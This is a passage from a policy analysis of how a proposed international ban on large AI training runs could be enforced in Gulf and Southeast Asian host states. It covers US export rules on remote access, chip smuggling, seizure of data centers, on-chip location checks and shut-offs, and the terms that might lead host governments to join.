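G42's position is weaker. Its approval lapses on April 6 unless G42 has become a US company or Commerce extends the approval, so a future administration could cut G42 off by doing nothing. Commerce has not defined what becoming a US company means, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A change of registered address would give Washington much less control than American majority ownership and management. Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to serve as a template for other Gulf states, which makes the missing definition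 more important.

Just Security found it unclear what the United States had received in return for the exemptions. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported that critics feared G42 would rent the computing power to Beijing. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one abroad.

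### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under American arms embargoes and include China and Russia. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, following an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order's title suggests that the White House is far from banning actual superintelligence.

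Suppliers and data centers must check who their customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly. They cannot avoid responsibility by refusing to ask, because American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. A data center that starts serving such customers after its chips arrive also needs a license. One already serving them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or it risks losing future shipments.

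The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. It is possible to convert this into a training run:

1. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.
2. The threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.
3. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second.
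4. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 3.3 million seconds, or between five and six weeks.

A Chinese customer could therefore stay just under the American threshold and still exceed the draft agreement's limit on training. The draft would require a government to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about a 47th of the American threshold. That threshold suits a policy of slowing China's largest developers, for whom 760 chips are of little use, but it would be far too high for enforcing a ban.

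The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. ByteDance, one of the customers in Johor, runs some of the largest in the world. The chips that rank videos can generally also train language models, so a ban with the same exemption would need a way to tell how operators were using them.

### Whether it reaches the Gulf

The remote-access control covers data centers "wherever located", so it applies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. G42's exemption does not cover this control, because Commerce placed it in part 744 of the export regulations, which deals with dangerous uses and users. Under the July text, approved organizations must still obey part 744. G42 and Microsoft would therefore each need a license to rent a Chinese developer more compute than the threshold.

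Chips sent to Saudi Arabia and Qatar also need a license, whoever the customer is, because both countries belong to Country Group D:4, a list based on missile-technology concerns. Commerce can therefore refuse a shipment to Humain without showing knowledge of a Chinese tenant. To refuse one to G42 in the UAE, Commerce would first have to remove the company from the approved list or let its approval lapse.

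The control has a large gap as a tool for enforcing a ban, because it depends on the customer's nationality. A company founded in Abu Dhabi by unemployed American researchers could rent every chip in Stargate UAE without triggering it, although Russia could not, at least openly. To enforce a ban, Commerce would have to extend the control to all customers and define the forbidden use by the size of the training run. It has the legal means to control use, but a data center can check who owns a customer far more easily than it can check the purpose of the customer's calculations.

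The threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers may change, because the public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to question both. The rule's summary includes no change to the UAE's July exemptions.

### Five new license countries and a halt in shipments

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower export status, and companies involved in it risk being barred from receiving American goods.

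Malaysia had already tried to reassure Washington by requiring permits, from July 2025, for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, with 30 days' notice. It was still put on the new list. Other host governments may conclude that partial cooperation gains them little, though the Commerce Department may have judged that Malaysia's controls were not working.

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that Dell and Supermicro told buyers their orders would not ship. It was unclear whether the halt would last or was only a pause while the companies worked out how to comply.

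The best evidence that suppliers can act fast is that Nvidia apparently stopped shipments before most buyers could have applied for the licenses the rule required. A company that fears prosecution may go further than the law requires, which would help a coalition in the first weeks of a ban.

Cloud companies have also reacted. In early December, Bitdeer AI Cloud blocked internet addresses in Group D:5 countries and strengthened its checks on all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026). The customer checks matter more than the address block, which users can evade by routing their traffic through another country. The block also misses a Chinese company's office in Singapore, even though the rule covers such offices.

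Some chips get through even when suppliers refuse to sell. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took around 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. China is a much larger market than any host state and has more people working to evade the controls. Still, a thousand H100s, enough for a minor breach of the ban, would be less than 1% of the 140,000 estimate.

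### What host states can offer or withhold in return

It is hard to explain by computing power alone why the UAE received the exemptions in 2026 and Malaysia did not. Malaysia has far more working chips, and the UAE has fewer than planned. The UAE has more to offer Washington, and diversion risk also explains part of the difference, since American officials suspect several Southeast Asian companies of passing chips to China.

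Investment is the most visible part. The Federal Register text values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure probably includes pledges, because official statistics have shown direct investment of only tens of billions in recent years. The UAE's pledge of $1.4 trillion over a decade would take about a quarter of its output each year, so the United States is unlikely to receive all of it. But losing the money would embarrass a president who has announced it, which gives Abu Dhabi influence even if much of it never arrives.

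Military cooperation probably matters more. The same text credits the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and Freifeld links the July exemptions to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy. An administration that needed Emirati bases during a war would hesitate to cut off the country's chips over a suspected training run. The Emiratis also rely on American missile defenses. If both sides have much to lose, an American threat to cut off chips may be less believable than Washington's legal powers suggest.

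Chip companies also want to sell, and they helped build the opposition to the Diffusion Rule. Freifeld notes that the July exemptions create revenue for American technology firms. A ban would strengthen this pressure, because American developers who could no longer train larger models would order fewer chips, giving Nvidia more reason to look for buyers in host states. Many of those sales could be for lawful inference, which would make a general refusal to sell harder to defend.

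The reported financial ties are harder to assess. MGX used USD1, a digital currency, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1's issuer, World Liberty Financial, has links to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). An issuer generally keeps the interest on the dollars backing its tokens, so at 4% interest, $2 billion in tokens could bring in about $80 million a year while they stayed in circulation. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs MGX, had agreed four days before Donald Trump's inauguration to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

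The July text promises that Commerce will "favorably review" applications involving MGX to send chips to the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. No public evidence shows that the payments influenced the rule, and the war gave Washington separate reasons to reward Abu Dhabi. But even the appearance of influence could harm a ban, because if other governments thought that a host could buy an exemption, they would have less reason to accept American judgments about who had broken the rules.

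American policy also depends on which officials prevail. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). That same month, Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 chips for Qatar. A host state that disliked one decision could reasonably hope for a better one within a year or two. A treaty would make such reversals harder for an American president but could not prevent them.

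### Chinese chips as a substitute

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main alternative to Nvidia's. The 910C, its leading AI chip in 2025, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly four-fifths as many as an H100 and under a third as many as a GB300. Replacing 35,000 GB300s would take

(8.75 × 10^19) ÷ (7.8 × 10^14) ≈ 112,000 chips

The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A single order on this scale would have taken more than half of them. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and the same order would take about a fifth of those. The narrow points described above still limit Chinese production. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories waste more of the silicon they process, and American controls restrict China's purchases of HBM.

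Chinese chip exports started very small. In 2025 Huawei reportedly offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, without completing a deal. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system based on Huawei hardware, but the ministry withdrew the announcement within about a day. The US Commerce Department had just warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export law. The Gulf's main AI companies have had little reason to take that risk while Nvidia is willing to sell to them.

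Mostly indirect evidence from 2026 suggests that China is still short of chips. In January Washington began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese customers case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November it was still trying to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. Those companies would have less need to rent if Huawei could supply enough good chips at home. Beijing is unlikely to send large numbers of chips to the Gulf while its own developers are short of them.

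Quality is a problem mainly for the largest runs. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train one of its models on Ascend chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia for training, while continuing to use Ascend for inference. The reported causes included software problems and unreliable connections. But Huawei researchers trained Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascend processors. Training this 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens took about 6 × (1.35 × 10^11) × (1.32 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft agreement's limit.

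A small shipment would be enough for a minor breach of the ban. Three thousand of the older Ascend chips have about the capacity of 1,000 H100s and could reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly a month. But a host that hoped to build superintelligence by scaling up would need far more chips than China has ever exported.

### Why Washington and Beijing would both have to refuse

The strength of a threat to withhold chips depends on how much better those chips are than the best substitute. In 2026, American chips are much better. The UAE gave up Chinese suppliers to get them, and it would lose years of planned growth if it had to switch back. If the United States refused to sell and China agreed to, a host could still build a slower and more expensive cluster, and China would gain a customer that the United States had lost.

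A ban could make Chinese chips easier to get. Chinese developers now take nearly all of them, but if they had to stop training larger models, Huawei would have chips to spare and a reason to sell them abroad. The American surplus would grow for the same reason. The Chinese and American governments would each have to restrain their own companies just as foreign sales became more attractive, and each would suspect the other of letting a few shipments through. The draft agreement's bar on supplying non-Parties is meant to stop such sales, but someone would have to check that both countries obeyed it.

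The United States and China would also have to agree on which host to punish. If inspectors suspected a training run at a military site in Abu Dhabi, China might demand an immediate end to chip sales, while the United States might want more proof before punishing a partner that had helped it against Iran. The positions could reverse if the suspect were a Chinese partner. Either power could keep a host supplied by delaying its decision, without openly breaking the agreement.

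No other country could easily supply the missing chips if both held firm. TSMC and the memory makers depend on American tools, and a new supplier would need years to develop replacements. A host would then have only the chips it had already imported and whatever it could smuggle. Malaysia could still have more than half a million H100-equivalents in Johor.

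## Reaching chips that are already installed

Nvidia's chips do not need regular permission from Nvidia to run, so those in Johor could keep running for years after the last shipment. Stopping a banned training run there would require some control over the site, the people who maintain it or the chips themselves.

### Who runs the machines

The operator usually matters more than the owner of the building, because the operator controls which programs the chips run. The table sorts the main kinds of site by operator. The last column is an inference, since no government has seized a large AI cluster.

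| Site | Whose law binds the operator | Whose consent a banned run would need | If the host government seizes the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE (OpenAI and Oracle) | American and Emirati | Both American companies | It gets the chips but loses the operators' staff and software |
| Microsoft's sites in the UAE | American and Emirati | Microsoft | The same, with servers that may be harder to restart |
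| A national champion's own cluster (G42, Humain) | The host's, plus American export law | The champion, and so in effect the host government | Little changes, because the same managers can carry on |
| A regional cloud company (MEEZA in Qatar) | The host's, plus American export law | The company, or only a tenant who deceives it | Local staff could keep the site running |
| A site with Chinese tenants (Johor) | Malaysian for the building, Chinese for the tenants | The tenant | Malaysia gets the chips but has no team that could use them for a large run |

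G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI with Oracle and other partners, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. The partners announced in 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. A banned run there would therefore need the help of American companies whose staff the US government could prosecute. Other parts of the campus may also depend on American companies, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Google were negotiating to become tenants, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025).

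In October 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that only data centers managed by approved American operators could run the chips newly licensed for the UAE, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported. The Commerce Department dropped that condition a month later, when it licensed the Emirati company G42.

Johor's data centers might be easier to control under a ban than they are now. The Chinese companies renting them answer to Beijing, which currently benefits from their access to American chips. If China joined the ban, it could order those companies to stop, while Malaysia controlled the buildings and the power.

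### What a host would gain by seizing a site

A government could take over a data center in a day, with the chips, power supply and cooling in working order. But within hours the operator could remotely lock the accounts and delete the data. A new team would have to wipe the machines, install other software and get thousands of chips working together again. Most of the necessary software is free to download, but large cloud companies make it harder to install by fitting their servers with security chips that accept only software the company has signed. A competent team might need a few weeks to a few months to get the data center running again.

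American export law would do little to prevent a seizure of chips in the UAE. According to the Federal Register, the July 2026 exemption for Emirati government agencies covers transfers within the country as well as imports. If the armed forces took over OpenAI's chips, the transfer itself would apparently not need a license. Separate American rules on dangerous uses would still apply, and OpenAI could sue, but neither would stop the chips from running.

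An American operator makes it much harder for the host government to break the ban secretly. The government would have to evict a well-known company, and other governments would learn of it the same day. If a national champion ran the cluster, a few officials and managers could keep the decision to themselves.

### G42's promised American owners

The reported promise to make G42 mostly American-owned would move its clusters closer to the Stargate model. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September its executives had held exploratory talks about a majority stake. The options include an American majority shareholder and a new company in the United States, but G42 has made no final decision, according to TNW's *G42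 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

An American majority shareholder could appoint managers who would refuse to carry out a banned run. A new American company, by contrast, might only hold contracts while an Emirati company kept running the machines. G42 already has American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft has the right to audit how G42 uses its technology.

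TNW argues that ownership would turn a license into a property right. That is true for access to new chips, but a property right in Abu Dhabi depends on Abu Dhabi's courts and police. The Dubai company DP World faced the same problem in Djibouti, which seized its container terminal in 2018. Years of rulings in DP World's favor in London did not get the terminal back. American owners of G42 could likewise win compensation after a seizure without regaining control of the chips in time to stop a training run.

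In February 2026, G42 also announced that it intended to verify the location and physical control of its American chips, log their use and track their workloads cryptographically. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) describes the plan as an attempt to reassure Washington. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the plan would let American officials confirm that nobody was using the clusters in breach of export rules.

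Part of this system exists. The State Department acknowledged that G42's secure computing environment was operational, but G42 and its partners were still "exploring" a shared view of the monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The system could expose a deceptive tenant, but it would be much weaker against the Emirati government, which could order G42 to falsify the records or switch off the monitoring. If the data suddenly stopped, Washington would at least know that something was wrong.

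The legal basis has weakened too. Earlier export licenses set security conditions and limited Chinese remote access. According to Just Security, these terms lapsed in the UAE when the July exemptions removed the need for licenses. The November rule restored controls on large Chinese customers, but much of the remaining protection now depends on what G42 chooses to offer.

### Saudi Arabia's plan for data centers under foreign law

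Saudi Arabia has proposed putting some of its data centers under other countries' laws. Its draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would create "data embassies", which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines as data centers in one country under the legal jurisdiction of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, mainly to keep safe copies of Estonian government records. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes three kinds in the Saudi draft:

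- A private hub serves only a foreign government, which runs it under its own law. Its staff would have immunities like those of diplomats.
- An extended hub belongs to an outside operator and also follows the foreign country's law.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi-registered company serves foreign customers. Courts in the customers' home country could issue binding orders about their data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them.

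If an extended hub operated under the law of a country that had joined the ban, both that country's courts and the Saudi courts would have authority over the operator. A virtual hub might give the foreign country's courts authority over tenants, though an order about customer data may not apply to a calculation in progress. A private hub could be dangerous if the foreign government had stayed outside the ban, because its immunities might keep inspectors out. Saudi Arabia would still be responsible if it had joined, since Article I of the draft agreement makes each Party responsible for activity within its borders as well as its jurisdiction.

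The Saudi cabinet could end a hub agreement to protect national security or because diplomatic relations had ended. The foreign government would then have 120 days to retrieve its data, according to EnterpriseAM. If 35,000 GB300s kept operating during that period, they could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that some analysts saw the draft law as a way to obtain chips that American controls kept out of Saudi Arabia. The country has since received chips under ordinary licenses, which may have made the law less urgent. It has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

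### How quickly a cut-off cluster would run down

A host that seized a site, or whose own champion broke the ban, would lose outside help at different speeds.

Cutting the **network links** would immediately stop a foreign customer from controlling a run remotely, but a team on site could continue it. The finished model would also be easy to move, since a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one disk.

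**Foreign engineers** could leave within days or weeks. Their departure would probably be the most serious early loss for the UAE, because it depends on foreign talent. A host could keep running current AI models, which can write and debug much of the software that the engineers would have handled. The models are less help with physical repairs, such as fixing a leaking cooling pipe or a badly seated cable.

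Withdrawing **software support** would take longer to have an effect. Installed drivers would keep working, though the host would miss security and bug fixes. A team that kept the same hardware and programs could probably manage without updates for a year or more.

**Spare parts** would matter gradually, as chips failed. Some of the best public figures come from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on as many as 16,384 H100s. In one 54-day period, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. It attributed 148 to faulty processors and 72 to the processors' memory. Applying these rates to G42's original license gives a rough estimate:

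1. The two kinds of fault add up to 220, or 1.3% of the 16,384 chips, in 54 days.
2. Over a full year, that comes to about 9%.
3. If every fault destroyed a chip, a cluster of 35,000 would have 35,000 × 0.91^3 ≈ 26,400 left after three years.

The real loss is probably smaller, because many of these faults clear after a restart or a simple repair. If the host lost 3% of its chips a year, it would still have 31,900. But losses could also be larger, because a fault in a shared power or cooling system can disable many healthy chips, and GB300s sit in dense racks of 72. The failure figures also come from H100s in their first years of use, and older chips may fail more often. Even if the host lost 20% a year, it would still have about 17,900 chips, almost as many as xAI plans for its first Saudi cluster.

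Frequent interruptions would slow a run before a shortage of chips did. At Meta's rate, a run on 35,000 chips would stop about every hour and a half. Meta still kept its chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time because its software found faults and restarted the run automatically, but a less experienced team would lose more time.

Withholding maintenance would be a poor way to stop a project that needed only four months, because determined owners can keep foreign machines running much longer than that. In 2022 Russia kept more than 400 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies, and Western manufacturers stopped supplying parts and support. Russian airlines took parts from some aircraft, bought other parts through intermediaries, and kept most of the fleet flying for years. An AI cluster is easier to keep running in one respect, since a failed chip endangers nobody.

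### What a location check can establish

Because the threat of decay works so slowly, several governments and researchers have looked for controls inside the chip. The simplest is a location check. A trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, which answers using a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

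A server in Dubai could therefore show that a chip was still in or near the UAE and had not gone to China. It could not show which of two neighboring buildings held the chip, who was using it or what it was computing. A chip that the Emirati army had seized would pass the test as long as it stayed in the country. Location checks address smuggling, which a ban also has to prevent, but hosts could commit most breaches without moving the chips.

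In late 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location. Installing it is optional, so a host can decline. Scher and colleagues point out that owners of existing chips can also avoid other remote controls by refusing to update the firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. They think remote verification is at an early stage and want inspectors to have physical access from the start.

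### Limits built into the chip

More ambitious designs would restrict what a chip can do. These are mostly proposals, and each would establish something different.

| Measure | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is near a trusted server | Its user and purpose |
| Expiring permission | The chip stops unless an authority renews its code | What it does before the code expires |
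| Limit on connections | The chip cannot join a large cluster | Small runs and additions to existing models |
| Proof of workload | Which program the chip ran | Whether an unfamiliar program broke the rules |

Expiring permission would change a host's position the most, because a seized cluster would stop when its codes ran out. With monthly codes, a host that broke the ban just after a renewal could keep using the chips for about 30 days. That is nearly long enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP on 35,000 GB300s, so the codes would have to expire sooner or the cluster would have to be smaller. Proof of workload would be more useful in a data center that remained under inspection, since inspectors could let legal inference continue and stop only what they had not approved.

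Robust mechanisms, which could resist an owner with physical possession of the chip, are estimated to be two to five years away. They would then appear in new chips, which suppliers can already withhold. Older chips could at best receive weaker controls through firmware updates. New chips will soon make up most of the world's computing capacity, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Half a million old chips in Johor would remain a problem even if every new chip had perfect controls.

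A mix of suppliers makes the task harder. Reuters reported that G42 was looking beyond Nvidia to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm for some of the Abu Dhabi campus's chips. Each of these companies, and Huawei, would need its own secure design. Otherwise, a host could do banned work on whichever chips had no limits.

### The Chip Security Act

As a first step, the United States is close to requiring safeguards on exported AI chips to detect smuggling. Lawmakers introduced the bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

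How much the law achieved would depend on the mechanism Commerce chose. It could accept inspections, company statements or signals that confirm a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement would establish little about a government willing to lie. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits, so an owner would have time to move evidence.

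The committee's text would cover chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country once the requirement takes effect. Chips that stay with the same owner in Johor or Abu Dhabi would apparently escape it. The bill is also meant only to detect diversion to forbidden destinations. It would not require a way to recognize a large training run or shut down a chip.

The bill has gained support quickly. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Hancock reports that turmoil at Nvidia in November gave supporters new arguments. The Senate Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,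 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and that Scott's approval was the last one supporters needed. As of December 5, the act is not law, and its final wording could differ from the committee's version.

### Why suppliers and hosts object

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but according to Newsroom America, Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not put this in writing. Foster's account covers only tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia could quickly build a secure shut-off.

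Nvidia publicly opposed shut-offs in 2025, saying that its chips contained no "kill switches" and that adding them would give hackers a weakness to exploit. The concern is reasonable, since an attacker who stole the authority's keys could disable data centers around the world at once. Customers might also prefer a supplier whose chips had no shut-offs.

Beijing has objected to American chip tracking too. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected location and shut-off functions in its H20 chips, and the company denied that the chips had them. Under a ban, China would have to accept similar functions in chips on its own soil, or at least in the host states, and trust that Washington was not using them to spy. A shut-off that required both American and Chinese approval would be easier for Beijing to accept, but either government could then protect a favored host by withholding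 its approval.

Host governments would face the most direct loss of control. A country that runs its ministries and banks on foreign chips would be giving foreign officials the power to turn those chips off, perhaps during a war. G42's framework suggests that Abu Dhabi will accept monitoring in return for more chips. No Gulf government has publicly offered to accept a shut-off, which would be a much larger concession.

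### Why an old cluster becomes more dangerous

Better training methods weaken all these controls. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a figure Scher and colleagues use. This is much faster than an aging cluster loses chips. The table follows a cluster of 35,000 GB300s that loses 9% of its chips a year, gets no replacements and runs at 40% utilization. The goal is to train a model as capable as a run of Grok 4's size could produce in the first year.

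| Years after the last delivery | Working chips | Computation needed | Time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 165 days |
| 1 | 31,900 | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 61 days |
| 2 | 29,000 | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 22 days |
| 3 | 26,400 | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 days |

After three years, a quarter of the chips would have failed, and the rest could do the job about 20 times as fast as the full cluster could at the start. The host would also need new chips less, so a threat to withhold them would be less effective. If robust on-chip limits took two to five years to develop, the computation needed for the job would fall 9-fold to 243-fold in the meantime.

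A ban should slow this trend because the draft agreement also restricts research into better training methods. If the yearly improvement fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, the same project would take 65 days in the third year instead of 8. With no improvement, it would take 219 days, which is longer than at the start. An improvement of about 10% a year would keep the project's length the same, so the cluster would become less dangerous only if research almost stopped. The threefold figure describes past progress in language models. The host would benefit only from methods that its researchers discovered or found in published work, or that new hires brought with them.

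Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with cutting the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Existing models could speed up the search for the next such improvement. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on training would no longer be enough once AI could do much of AI research, because running finished models would then help produce better ones. A host could do that research on installed chips without first doing a large training run.

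Monitoring would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters to keep up. With threefold progress each year, keeping the same assurance after three years would mean lowering the draft agreement's limit for undeclared clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one. Suppliers would have their best chance to install controls on old chips in the first year or two, when hosts still wanted new chips enough to accept a firmware update in exchange.

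## Agreeing terms on which host states would join

A host government could refuse the firmware updates and inspections that would bring its installed chips under control, so a ban would need terms it would accept. The draft agreement would let host states keep much of their lawful business but give them almost no power over the rules.

### What the draft offers and what it asks

Under the draft, a host that joined could:

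- keep its data centers in place and in private hands, running older models
- buy new chips with a presumption of approval, which non-Parties would not have
- avoid contributing to the regular budget, which members of the Executive Council fund
- send staff to the division that decides which AI research to restrict.

Scher and colleagues also list security and access to AI infrastructure as possible rewards for joining, without saying what either would consist of. In return, the host would have to:

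- register its large chip clusters and give inspectors continuing physical access
- merge sites if the technical body asked, and try to keep AI chips apart from other computers
- close any facility where nobody could verify what the chips were doing
- give a domestic agency the job of enforcing the limits on research
- obtain American and Chinese inspectors' written approval for every supervised training run, and use only techniques on an approved list.

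Saudi Arabia would need both signatures to train another model the size of its 7-billion-parameter ALLaM.

Some of these duties would be more burdensome than they first appear. Cloud data centers often mix AI chips with the servers that hold customers' files, so a host might have to rebuild some sites or let foreign inspectors work beside servers holding a bank's records. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away from a training facility, which would partly address this. Lenders would probably worry more about sudden rule changes. The head of the technical body could tighten the training limits, or lower the size at which a host must declare a cluster, and the change would apply immediately for 30 days before it needed the Council's approval.

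### Rule by two powers

The proposed supervisory Council would have no seat for any host state. Scher and colleagues say it emulates the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, but that board has 35 members, and Gulf states have served on it.

The Council would also have to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a visit to one of its own data centers. The two powers would still watch each other with satellites and spies, but Qatar or Singapore could do much less surveillance and would mostly have to rely on what the two powers told them. In the path to adoption that MIRI sketches, hosts would also join only after the United States and China had negotiated the limits and tested the inspections together.

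India has refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1960s over this kind of inequality, calling it discriminatory because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. The draft is fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would obey the same training limits as everyone else and, as the leaders, would give up the most, but it is still unequal in who grants exceptions and judges suspected violators.

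Scher and colleagues at MIRI reply that the Council can grow, and expect that it may take in states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. They leave membership to negotiation and want few members at first so that the Council can act quickly. A review conference every three years would also give other Parties a chance to complain. But either founder could veto a new member, so a host that wanted a seat should demand it before joining. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have stronger claims than any Gulf state, since the chip industry cannot do without their machines and memory, while the UAE has mainly money and sites to offer.

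### What a coalition could offer

A Council seat would cost the coalition no money and would answer the complaint about two-power rule. But consensus gives every member a veto, including over inspections of its own data centers. If each member independently supports a justified inspection 90% of the time, a council of two approves 81% of them (0.9^2), a council of five approves 59%, and a council of 15 approves 21%. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member council vote to stop it. With a similar rule, the coalition could seat several hosts without letting any one of them block inspections of its own data centers.

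Compensation would appeal most to states that had already built data centers when the ban began. If half of a site with 35,000 GB300s lost its tenants, replacing the rent would cost about $1.1 billion a year, assuming the tenants had paid $10 an hour for each GB300 and rented them 70% of the time. At the same price per unit of computing and the same level of use, replacing the rent from half of DayOne Nusajaya in Johor would cost about $7 billion a year. The draft has no fund for this. Its commentary notes that the US constitution would let the government take chips from their American owners if it paid for them. Foreign owners could reasonably ask for similar treatment. The coalition would have to limit compensation to chips installed before a fixed date, or states that saw a ban coming would build more to claim more.

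Annual payments would also deter cheating better than a lump sum, which a host could accept and cheat later, because the host would risk losing future payments. At a discount rate of 5%, $1.1 billion a year for ten years is worth about $8 billion today. Losing that income would raise a host's potential loss from $20 billion to $28 billion. A banned customer would then have to pay the host about $4 billion more, assuming an even chance that other governments discovered the breach and acted on it.

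For similar money, the coalition could pay hosts to run declared facilities and get useful computing in return. It would reserve a fixed amount of capacity each year in Johor or Abu Dhabi for permitted work, such as running older models for member governments. The host would earn rent, and inspectors would already be on site. The most likely opponents are data center owners in the United States and China, who would also have idle chips after a ban and would want the same contracts.

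Security guarantees would matter most to Gulf states. In October 2025 Donald Trump ordered the United States to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to US security. Five months later Iran was striking Gulf states that hosted American forces, so such an order does not reliably deter an attack. A later president can also revoke it. A treaty would be firmer but would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The United States would also struggle to make its protection depend on compliance with a ban while it needed Emirati or Qatari bases. Malaysia and Indonesia avoid military alliances and would have little use for a guarantee.

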